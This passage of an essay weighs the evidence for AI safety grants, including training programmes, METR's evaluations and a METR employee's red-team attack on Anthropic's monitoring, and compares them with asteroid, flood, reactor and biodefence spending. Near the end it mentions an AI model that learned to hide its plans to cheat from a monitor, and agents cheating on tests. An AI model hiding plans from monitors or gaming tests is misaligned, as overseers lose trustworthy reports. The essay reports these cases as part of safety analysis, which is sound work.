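Holton and Yagudin think the middle row is the most reasonable. The camp's organisers commissioned the work, and Arb's directors are former participants, but readers can check the assumptions and redo the calculations.

The organisers of a 2022 online course on AI alignment made a similar estimate. They accepted 342 people, of whom 18 already worked on AI safety. Two years later, 123 did. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had wanted to enter the field before the course, and the organisers thought the course had been decisive for most of the other 20. At £440 per student, it cost about £1,400 per newcomer, or about £7,500 if only those 20 are counted.

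### Career changes at 80,000 Hours

In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours reported a weighted total of career changes and updated the weights. Such a total depends on how many people changed careers and on opinions about which careers matter most. In a later user survey, about half of 2,138 respondents said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 26 said it had reduced it. Only 266 said there was more than a 30% chance that 80,000 Hours had caused them to take a new job or course.

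80,000 Hours has better evidence for its headhunting service. It reported in 2025 that 491 searches had led to 24 known placements in which the search made some difference. In 15 of that year's cases, the employer had not been considering the person, and the person hadn't applied by another route. Even then, the employer might have found someone equally good without the search.

The job board reaches more people. For its *Half-year update* on late 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements. At the 45 organisations with usable answers, about 21% of the top candidates had come through the board. Since the rest had come from elsewhere, many of the jobs would probably have gone to a good candidate anyway.

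After a 2025 analysis suggested that its ads weren't attracting the most promising people cheaply enough, 80,000 Hours decided to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million. Over two and a half years, it had spent $4.8 million on online advertising and YouTube sponsorships, with results that generally met or exceeded its expectations.

### Small grants, two years later

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes small grants, many of them for AI safety. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, briefly searched the internet for the results of 23 grants that were at least two years old:

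| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Grants that met or exceeded expectations received 41% of the money. If every grant about which very little information was available also succeeded, the figure would be 76%. That is possible, since Sempere's follow-up on some of the grants turned up work that was unpublished or hard to find.

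Success here means progress on an early step toward reducing AI risk. The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his videos' average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its value depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or wider social change, which is hard to measure.

### Coefficient Giving's case for recruitment

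A Coefficient Giving team that funds training and recruitment gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal argues that such work is still underrated. She starts by arguing that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety can nearly double their own lifetime contribution, if careers are reasonably easy to influence.

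Her main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The team asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without suggesting any. A programme the team was funding appeared on 60% of the lists. University groups appeared on 25% and 80,000 Hours on 20%.

The survey is good evidence that people in the field value these programmes, but weaker evidence that the programmes enlarged the field, because it left out people who attended the same groups and then did something else. If students who are already interested tend to join a university group, most future researchers will have belonged to one even if the groups change nobody's plans.

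### From a donation to company practice

METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviews companies' safety claims. Its first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, which brings big donors together, and METR's share was about $17 million. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes METR's plans to test how well AI systems can act on their own. METR also receives money from foundations and UK AISI, but it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR had not accepted payment from these companies for evaluations, though they gave it free access to models.

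Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic's "An update on independent evaluators" announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees, and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions to their reports but not veto them. In November, OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

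METR had published critical findings before these agreements. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

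METR also wrote an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. In March, METR had published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. Separately, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

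| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Donors paid for METR's work | Documented | Published funding announcements |
| The money helped METR get access | Plausible | Evaluators need skilled staff, but only companies can grant access |
| METR published critical findings | Documented | Its reviews of Anthropic's reports |
| Anthropic revised a report that METR was reviewing | Documented | Two versions of the sabotage report |
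| Anthropic made its systems safer because of METR | Plausible | METR found vulnerabilities that Anthropic had good reason to fix |
| The autumn 2026 agreements changed company decisions | Unknown | The agreements are very recent |
| A catastrophe became less likely | Unknown | Nobody has measured this |

A revised report is a modest result. Anthropic could improve its argument without changing anything about the model.

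### Would it have happened anyway?

Companies and governments now fund much of the same work as donors, which makes it harder to tell what a donor's grant changed. AI developers employ safety researchers, and UK AISI tests models and supports METR. GiveWell had a similar difficulty with its drug-supply grants in Tanzania.

Several funders may also claim the same success. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, has support from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). If three funders each credited themselves with everything FAR.AI achieved, they would count its benefits three times.

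For training programmes, a placement adds a researcher to the field only if the person would not have entered it otherwise and nobody equally good would have taken the job:

added researchers = placements × share who would not have entered anyway × share of jobs that would not have been filled as well

Suppose a programme places 100 people. If both shares are 30%, it adds 9 researchers, and if both are 70%, it adds 49. The same alumni survey could fit either result. Helping someone enter the field a year earlier also has value, but much less than adding a whole career.

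The next donation may add less than earlier ones did. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, most of which would usually go unspent otherwise. More money would achieve little for a funder in that position until it hired more staff. However, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* says that the grants it recommends to outside donors can typically be two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its main funder. This could be true if Good Ventures leaves some good projects unfunded, but nobody has measured the final benefit of either set of grants.

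### Could safety grants do harm?

Most of these evaluations assume that more AI safety work is good, and Holton and Yagudin state this assumption openly. Bergal accepts that recruitment can do harm by misrepresenting ideas, alienating potential supporters or giving power to the wrong people, and mentions Sam Bankman-Fried. She believes the benefits have been substantially larger, but calls this her personal best guess.

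Critics worry that safety work speeds up AI development, as reinforcement learning from human feedback may have done. Fellowships may also prepare people for jobs building more powerful systems. One MATS alum, who probably would not have gone into technical research without the program, was less than 70% sure that doing so was good.

Defenders of training programmes reply that the safety field is much smaller, so each extra person matters more there. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme adds 500 to each group. The ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. If dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived in ten years, 5% more capabilities researchers might bring it forward by about six months. But by then the safety field would have done about 14,300 person-years of work instead of 10,000. In this simple model, a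 programme reduces the total amount of safety work only if it sends more than ten people into capabilities for each one it sends into safety.

The model treats everyone as equally productive, which is a serious weakness. One person whose discovery speeds up the whole field by 5% has the same effect on the arrival date as 500 ordinary researchers. Founding a company that competes to build the most capable AI systems, as Anthropic does, can matter even more. Anthropic's defenders say that a safety-minded competitor can raise standards across the industry. OpenAI's agreement with METR came a month after Anthropic's, which fits that claim, but OpenAI had just been through several serious incidents and had its own reasons to invite outside scrutiny.

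Another common reply is that companies would soon have made the same technical advances themselves. Donors should then apply the same test to the benefits, because companies might also have invented many of the safety techniques that donors paid for.

Critics also fear false assurance. A company could truthfully say that METR agreed its model posed very little risk, and leave out that METR found the company's evidence inadequate. METR reduces this danger by publishing its disagreements and refusing payment for evaluations. It has also tried to correct the impression that it officially oversees every leading AI company. But it still depends on companies for access, and the pressure to approve a model will be greatest when the model is both valuable and dangerous.

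Evidence could settle the direction of some of these effects. For fellowships, researchers could compare the later jobs of accepted applicants with those of applicants who narrowly missed out. Someone who doesn't know which group each person belongs to would judge whether each job is mainly safety or capabilities work. For a safety technique, historians could check how quickly product teams adopted it and whether other groups were close to the same discovery. For external reviews, a company could record its release decision and planned safeguards before seeing the review, then record any changes afterwards. If companies often used a favourable review to justify weaker safeguards, reviews might be doing harm. The effect of founding a company such as Anthropic is much harder to determine, because nobody can observe the AI industry without it.

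### Getting better evidence

By 2026, none of 17 prominent AI safety training programmes had published a comparison with rejected applicants or a randomized trial, though many already had the records they would need. About 2,200 people applied to the MATS programme for summer 2026, which made around 120 offers and waitlisted another 63 people. MATS (2026) found that application information explains at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. This figure covers only people who were admitted, so applications are probably more informative about the whole pool. Still, choosing between applicants near the cut-off must involve a lot of luck, so a programme would lose little by choosing among them by lottery.

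The main obstacle is sample size. If half of those who missed out ended up in AI safety anyway, a trial would need about 60 people per group to reliably detect a rise to 75%, and nearly 400 per group to detect a rise to 60%. Programmes would probably have to pool their results.

Another objection to a lottery near the cut-off is that MATS mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with. Some people at the programme also think AI is advancing too fast to risk a weaker group of fellows. A few exceptional applicants may produce most of the benefit, and the lottery would not include them, but they are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. The lottery would help a donor decide whether to fund more places, but would be less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

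Researchers can compare fellows with rejected applicants without a lottery. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* describes a publication tracker with 584 entries for its fellows, which MATS could extend to people on the waiting list. Economists have evaluated research grants this way. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* cites a Swiss study that compared funded applicants with unfunded ones. Researchers have to follow all the rejected applicants, not only those who apply again, who may be unusually strong.

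Like GiveWell, funders could also record predictions, with separate figures for fellows and for people on the waiting list. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) gives reasons for 21 grants, and such explanations helped Sempere judge the results. During that round, an unexpected donation of about $715,000 led the fund to reopen applications for two weeks. Comparing grants from before and after the reopening would give some idea of what extra money achieved.

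Published reviews of past grants remain rare. Coefficient Giving has studied MATS in detail but has not released its analysis. Sempere kept most of his individual assessments private, partly because a mistaken or harsh review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. That is a good reason for discretion about a $30,000 grant to one researcher, but a much weaker one for a $10 million grant to an organisation, because a reviewer can discuss an organisation's results without singling anyone out.

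## How governments fund protection against disasters they cannot test

Governments also pay for protection whose final benefit nobody can measure in a trial. A trial of dikes, for example, could mean leaving half a country's coast undefended for a thousand years, which no government would do. Officials have instead relied on records of smaller events, engineering calculations, tests of individual parts and sometimes little more than warnings from experts.

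### Asteroids

*NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, a history of the agency's asteroid search, attributes much of the early momentum to a comet's collision with Jupiter in July 1994. In 1998 Congress gave NASA ten years to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids and comets at least a kilometre wide. The NASA scientist David Morrison explained the choice of size at a 2002 hearing, summarised in the House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005). He thought the greatest danger came from objects just large enough to fill the stratosphere with dust and disturb the climate worldwide, rather than from the much larger ones that cause mass extinctions.

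NASA was spending only about $3.5 million a year on the search in 2003, and it reached the goal, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids*. Astronomers can calculate most asteroids' orbits about a century ahead, so finding an asteroid usually shows that it won't hit Earth in that time. Once they have found nine-tenths of the large asteroids and none is heading for Earth, the estimated chance of a large impact in that period falls to roughly a tenth of what it was. Congress could therefore see how much the search had reduced the estimated risk, even though no large asteroid had hit Earth.

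The next mandate was less successful. In 2003 a NASA team used a cost-benefit method to decide how far to extend the search. According to SpaceRef's *NASA Releases Near-Earth Object Search Report* (2003), the team recommended cataloguing 90% of potentially hazardous objects larger than 140 metres. Universe Today put the cost at $236 million over 20 years, or $397 million for a space-based search that would take seven years. A senior NASA official had told Congress that a wider search would be premature, but in 2005 Congress set the 140-metre target with a deadline of 2020.

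By April 2025 NASA had found only about 45% of these objects. The astronomer Amy Mainzer told Congress that nobody had deployed telescopes sensitive enough for the search (Mainzer, *Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer*, 2025). Congress had accepted the argument for a wider search long before it paid for the equipment. A suitable space telescope is now under construction, but *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2025) reports that funding constraints delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised its cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The inspector general also found that only one full-time civil servant was overseeing the planetary defence office.

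NASA could test asteroid deflection directly, and did so in September 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The mission cost $324.5 million, according to The Planetary Society's *Cost of the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) mission*. NASA had defined success as changing Dimorphos's orbital period by at least 73 seconds. The impact shortened it by 32 minutes, according to Banks (2022), *DART mission successfully hits asteroid in first-of-its-kind test*.

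The push was so large partly because rock flying off the surface added to it, and that effect depends on what an asteroid is made of. *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the European spacecraft Hera, which arrived in November 2026, found that the impact had flattened one whole side of Dimorphos and left it tumbling. DART is strong evidence that a spacecraft can move an asteroid, but weaker evidence of how far it would move a different one.

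### Dikes in the Netherlands

In February 1953 a storm broke through Dutch sea dikes and killed more than 1,800 people. The damage came to about 10% of the country's yearly output, according to *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*. Until then, Dutch engineers had strengthened dikes mainly from practical experience, without a specified level of safety (TU Delft's *Optimization Example*). The government appointed a commission to prevent another disaster, and the mathematician David van Dantzig worked out how high the dikes should be.

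No dike is high enough for every possible flood, so Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, added the cost of building to the expected cost of all future floods and looked for the height that made the total smallest. At that height, one more centimetre costs exactly as much as the damage it prevents on average. In its simplest form, the answer is:

extra height = (1 ÷ α) × ln(p × V × α ÷ (r × k))

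Here *p* is the yearly chance that the sea rises above the existing dike, *V* is the value of everything behind it, *k* is the cost of each extra metre and *r* is the interest rate. The number α measures how quickly floods become rarer as they get higher, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Van Dantzig's deliberately pessimistic inputs for Central Holland, in the west of the country, included a 4.25-metre dike with a 0.38% yearly chance of flooding, 10 billion guilders of property and a cost of 42 million guilders per metre. With α at 2.6 and interest at 2% after subtracting economic growth, the simple formula gives:

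(1 ÷ 2.6) × ln(0.0038 × 10 billion × 2.6 ÷ (0.02 × 42 million)) ≈ 1.8 metres

That gives a dike of about 6.1 metres. His fuller model allowed for dikes slowly sinking and doubled the value of the property to account for human lives and social disruption. It gave 6.73 metres with the most pessimistic inputs, but he thought about 6 metres was reasonable.

Even if the true value of the property were ten times higher or lower than estimated, the best height would change by only 0.9 metres. Building that much higher would cost about 37 million guilders, less than half a percent of the value of the property at risk. By contrast, an AI grant whose value is uncertain by a factor of ten could easily be either excellent or wasteful.

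Van Dantzig admitted that several of his inputs were little more than guesses. Reliable records of high tides went back only to 1888, and he extended a straight line on a graph far beyond them. The Dutch government later built on his work to set legal standards for flood protection, ranging from 1 in 1,250 a year along the upper rivers to 1 in 10,000 in the densely populated west. The stricter standard is for a flood expected about once in 10,000 years, a period roughly 150 times as long as his 65 years of records.

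Economists later found a mistake in his reasoning. As the country gets richer, a flood destroys more, so the chance of flooding should fall over time. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam) shows that the government should keep the expected yearly loss within limits, instead of restoring the same flood probability after each round of dike building. The old formula was still in use in 2006, when *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam and Morks) called the method behind the legal standards incomplete and incorrect.

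The Netherlands spent billions of guilders on its main storm barriers, which it finished in 1997. It has not had a major sea flood since 1953, which is reassuring, but that record is too short to confirm the official flood probabilities. A coast with a 1 in 10,000 chance of flooding each year has a 99% chance of staying dry for 70 years, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance still has a 93% chance.

### Nuclear reactors

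American regulators had no serious accidents at commercial reactors to count, so they estimated the danger from the failure rates of parts. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a study that took about three years and $4 million, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 1975. His team used fault trees, which start from a failure such as the loss of emergency cooling and work back through the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. Engineers could test many of those parts or look up how often they had failed elsewhere. The study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

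A fault tree can badly underestimate the risk of an accident if it treats failures as independent when they aren't. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of the failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a fire, both fail about one time in 1,000. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment.

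The study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors to the danger from meteorites. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the estimated accident rates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

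Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. At the study's rate of 1 meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was about 2.5%. At 1 per 2,000, it would have been 22%. The accident was therefore evidence that the study's figure was too low, though a single accident can't show by how much.

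The accident also bore out part of the study, in which Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of danger. It began with a small loss of cooling water through a stuck valve, and operators made it worse by misreading what was happening. Regulators later used the study's method more widely, mainly to find weak points. Joseph Carlsmith's six premises about AI could be useful in the same way even if his 5% estimate is unreliable, but he had no failure rates from tested parts to use in estimating their probabilities.

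### Drugs that nobody can test on patients

After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the US government wanted treatments for diseases that terrorists might spread. Companies had little reason to develop them. Hardly anyone would buy a smallpox drug, for example, because nobody was catching smallpox anymore. Project BioShield, which Congress created in 2004, set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to guarantee companies a buyer. Its first large contract was an $877.5 million deal with VaxGen for an anthrax vaccine. The government cancelled it two years later because VaxGen had missed a deadline to start a clinical trial.

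Researchers can't ethically give people anthrax or smallpox to see whether a drug works. Under a rule that took effect in 2002, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve such a drug on the basis of animal studies if they meet four conditions:

- Scientists understand reasonably well how the disease or poison does harm and how the drug prevents it.
- The drug works in more than one species, unless a single species is a well-established stand-in for humans.
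- The studies measure something closely related to the benefit people want, usually survival.
- There is enough information to choose an effective human dose.

The company must still test the drug's safety in people. If an attack or outbreak makes a human study possible, the company must also check whether the drug works.

The smallpox drug tecovirimat shows how far evidence from animals can be trusted. The US government agreed to buy about 2 million courses under a contract worth more than $400 million. The FDA approved the drug in 2018, after it had saved monkeys and rabbits infected with related viruses and had been taken safely by 359 healthy volunteers. Outbreaks of mpox, a disease caused by a close relative of the smallpox virus, then let researchers test it on patients. A randomized trial of 597 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, reported in 2024, found that sores healed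 no faster with the drug than with a placebo. A second trial, mainly of patients with a milder strain, also found no benefit.

Tecovirimat might still work if patients take it earlier, or against smallpox, which is much deadlier than mpox. But the animal results did not carry over to mpox, the closest human disease researchers could study. The FDA's decision was defensible because a stockpiled drug does little harm if it fails, and the alternative was no approved treatment.

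### A vaccination campaign against a pandemic that never came

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Tests showed that it had infected about 230 soldiers. Health officials feared a similar pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Congress provided $135 million for the plan.

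The virus did not spread beyond the base. More than 40 million people received the vaccine between October and December, when the government suspended the campaign because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people, or about 400 cases. Researchers had tested it on several thousand volunteers beforehand, but a trial with 5,000 people would have had about a 5% chance of including at least one such case.

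The outcome alone doesn't show that preparing was a mistake. Suppose there was a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill 100,000 Americans, and the vaccine would have prevented half of those deaths. Then the programme could have been expected to save 1,000 lives at $135,000 each, which is cheap by government standards.

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, whom the government asked to review the episode, made a more damaging criticism. They said officials had treated making a vaccine and giving it to everyone as a single decision. The government could have stored the doses and waited to see whether the virus spread. Waiting was risky too, since flu can spread across a country faster than clinics can vaccinate people. But by October months had passed without the virus reappearing, and nobody had decided in advance what evidence would stop the campaign.

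### Counter-terrorism after 2001

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied ordinary cost-benefit tests to American spending on domestic security. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they estimated that it had risen by about $75 billion a year after the attacks of September 2001. They assumed that the extra measures cut the risk by 45% and asked how many attacks would otherwise have to happen each year to justify the cost. For attacks that each do $100 million of damage, such as a car bomb in Times Square, the answer is:

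$75 billion ÷ (0.45 × $100 million) ≈ 1,667 a year, or more than four a day

Mueller and Stewart concluded that much of the spending was wasteful, but under their method the result depends heavily on the worst case considered. If an attack like those of 2001 costs $200 billion, the spending breaks even if one would happen about every 14 months without it. If the attack is a nuclear explosion in a city that does $5 trillion of damage, the spending breaks even at one every 30 years. Nobody can estimate the frequency of a nuclear attack like this from past cases, so defenders of the spending can always cite the possibility of one.

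Comparisons between individual measures depend less on guesses about the size of the threat. In earlier work on aviation, Stewart and Mueller estimated that strengthened cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved and armed air marshals about $180 million. Both measures protect against the same danger, so doubling the estimated threat would make both look better, but the doors would still cost far less per life saved.

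### Pricing catastrophe like road safety

American agencies routinely put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death. They use the extra pay people want for dangerous jobs and the amount people spend on safety to calculate what society would pay to prevent one death on average. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a low estimate of about $7 million. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, argue that these values justify far more spending on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations are given no weight.

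They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, or five-ninths of a population of nine billion. They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. For 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 expected lives. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount this by 7% a year for ten years:

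$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

The benefit is therefore about 1.6 times the cost, counting only American lives. They consider these assumptions conservative and think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic.

The weakest inputs are the size of the danger and how much of it the package removes. Shulman and Thornley take most of their risk figures from Toby Ord, who estimates a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade if it stays constant. The package would remove about 5% of that risk on their conservative assumption and 27% on the one they prefer. They support the lower figure by asking readers to imagine many possible versions of our world and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them,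 which makes the claim clearer but adds no evidence for it.

In the last two rows below, the true risk is a tenth of their figure and the package removes the same share of it as before:

| Assumptions | Value of the benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1-point reduction, $7 million per life, 7% discount | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| 0.5-point reduction, $11.8 million per life, 3% discount | $8.05 trillion | $20 |
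| First row with a tenth of the risk | $65 billion | $0.16 |
| Second row with a tenth of the risk | $805 billion | $2 |

The risk estimate could well be off by a factor of ten. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such numbers at all. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, agree that many measures against global catastrophes probably pass a standard cost-benefit test, but they cite Shulman and Thornley for this, so their agreement is not independent support.

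The pandemic measures, which account for most of the cost, have better evidence behind them. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth about $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. This argument rests on the assumption that the measures can prevent a fifth of such pandemics, not on a forecast of an unprecedented event.

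AI safety gets at most $10 billion of the package. On the conservative values, that spending breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 65,000, or 1 in 650,000 for each $1 billion. This is much lower than the 1 in 40,000 required for a donor comparing AI safety with malaria nets, because the government is willing to pay far more to save an American life than it costs to save a life with nets. The government could therefore have good reason to fund an AI project even if a donor would do better to buy nets.

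### How AI compares

| Danger | Past cases | Understanding of the cause | What people can test | Does the threat adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | Craters and tracked objects | Very good | Searches and deflection | No |
| Sea flood | Decades of tide records | Good | Dikes in ordinary storms | No |
| Reactor meltdown | Failed parts, few meltdowns | Good for machines, worse for operators | Pumps, valves and training | No |
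| Bioterrorism | Very few attacks | Good for diseases, poor for attackers | Drugs in animals, safety in people | Yes |
| AI catastrophe | Smaller incidents only | Poor | Safety methods on current models | Possibly |

AI has the weakest evidence in the first two columns. Van Dantzig extrapolated far beyond the flood records, but a once-in-10,000-years flood happens the same way as a smaller one, with seawater coming over a dike. No comparable theory connects an AI agent that cheats on a test to one that takes power from humanity.

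The strongest argument that precedent supports funding AI safety is that researchers can test its safeguards, as engineers test valves. But the safeguards may not fail independently, and testing each one alone would not reveal this. If a company uses one copy of a model to do a task and another to check the result, a blind spot they share could cause the first to make an error and the second to miss it, just as one fire can disable two pumps.

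AI experiments do well on one of the FDA's conditions for animal studies, variety, since researchers can repeat them on models from several developers. They do badly on another, understanding the cause, because nobody can yet fully explain why a model behaves as it does. The drug tecovirimat had disappointing results in people even though scientists understood how it blocked the virus.

An adapting threat can also make old results misleading. Terrorists, unlike asteroids, can respond to better defenses by choosing a less protected target. People who misuse AI can look for ways around a safeguard, and in one monitoring experiment, a model learned to hide its plans to cheat. A safety method that worked last year therefore needs retesting, preferably by people trying to defeat it.

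These cases show what governments have been willing to fund, which may be a poor guide to what they should fund. NASA's asteroid search, whose benefits astronomers can largely calculate, had a budget of $41 million in 2025. The extra spending on domestic security that Mueller and Stewart examined was more than 1,800 times as large, though the evidence for it was much weaker. Van Dantzig noticed the same problem in the 1950s. He considered valuing a human life at whatever the Dutch state already spent to save one, but the amounts varied enormously, and the largest went to dangers that caught the public's imagination. He decided that the authorities could not rely on past spending and would have to choose a figure they could defend.

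## Which standard of evidence to apply

Donors can't learn from past government spending how much evidence to demand, so they have to choose an evidential bar, the minimum strength of evidence a grant needs before they will fund it. Six bars come up repeatedly in this debate. Malaria nets pass all six, so the choice matters mainly for grants with weaker evidence.

### Requiring trials

The strictest standard is to fund only programmes whose final benefit, such as fewer deaths, researchers have measured in randomized trials. The best defence of this standard is that plausible programmes often disappoint when tested, as Peter Hurford argued in 2013. It also limits how far a persuasive applicant can sway a donor, because persuasion can't produce a trial result.

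Requiring trials to show that a programme reduces deaths would exclude two of GiveWell's four top charities, New Incentives and Malaria Consortium. Vitamin A supplementation would pass, even though GiveWell is less sure of it than of either excluded programme.

A more flexible standard requires trials where they are feasible and the best available evidence elsewhere. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They note that evidence-based policy in medicine has often prioritized randomized trials, but they consider the science of AI too immature for that, so they also count simulations, adversarial testing and historical cases as evidence.

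This standard requires only evidence that researchers can feasibly produce. But someone has to decide what is feasible, and an organisation that would rather avoid a trial has a reason to call it impossible. Prominent AI safety fellowships, for example, could run trials but have not published any. The best available evidence may also be very poor, and the standard doesn't define when evidence is too poor to act on.

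### Expected value and rare successes

Donors who maximize expected value after discounting set no minimum standard for the type of evidence. They fund whichever grant has the highest adjusted estimate, which lets them use weak evidence as well as strong. The main drawback is that the ranking can depend on guesses about the prior and the estimate error.

Hits-based giving also compares grants by expected value. Open Philanthropy's 2016 essay "Hits-based Giving" treats two $1 million grants as equally promising if one is certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

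On where to find the best grants, the essay also argued that an idea with good evidence has probably attracted other funders, because such evidence usually takes a lot of money and effort to produce. Some donors discount a grant for weak evidence, but a hits-based donor may also see weak evidence as a sign that others have neglected the idea.

Open Philanthropy's examples of hits-based giving include the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. It acknowledged that such examples might suffer from survivorship bias, since it didn't know how many similar projects had failed. *How many hits does hits-based giving get* proposed a study of how often the approach succeeds.

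Judging a hits-based funder by its results takes a long time. If each grant independently has a 10% chance of success, ten grants have a 35% chance of producing no successes, and a funder needs 29 grants for a 95% chance of at least one. Until then, a good strategy can produce the same results as a worthless one. Open Philanthropy declined to put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest or intellectual bubbles, which makes mistakes harder to notice. It tried to compensate by disclosing connections to decision-makers and seeking out counterarguments.

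Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the policy, is more cautious. The funder suspects its estimates are too high more often than too low, and treats this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants. It funds a project only if it is sure what success would look like. Its successes include early support for the protein designer David Baker, who won a Nobel prize in 2024. Its research grants for gene drives, which could spread genetic changes through malaria mosquitoes, have not yet saved any lives.

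### Dividing money between worldviews

Coefficient Giving also divides its money between several worldviews, or sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes four, focused on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific progress, and animals. The health worldview emphasises measurable results, while under the catastrophic-risk worldview a low-probability danger can be a reason to act. An AI grant therefore competes mainly with other catastrophic-risk work and rarely with malaria nets.

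The best argument for spreading money across areas is that some disagreements are about values, which more data can't settle. For example, trials can't show how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's. Spreading money also makes sense when a funder is large enough to fully fund the best projects in one area. Coefficient Giving thinks smaller donors can reasonably stick to one area.

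By splitting its budget among worldviews, the funder accepts that it will not maximize its impact by any single standard. This method also does not determine how much each worldview should get, and a mediocre grant can be approved if a worldview's share of the budget is more than its good projects can use.

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses one model to compare health, animal and catastrophic-risk funds (Rethink Priorities, 2026). These include GiveWell's All Grants Fund and Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund. According to Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*, the model combines 14 worldviews, and the fund's first round gave out more than $700,000.

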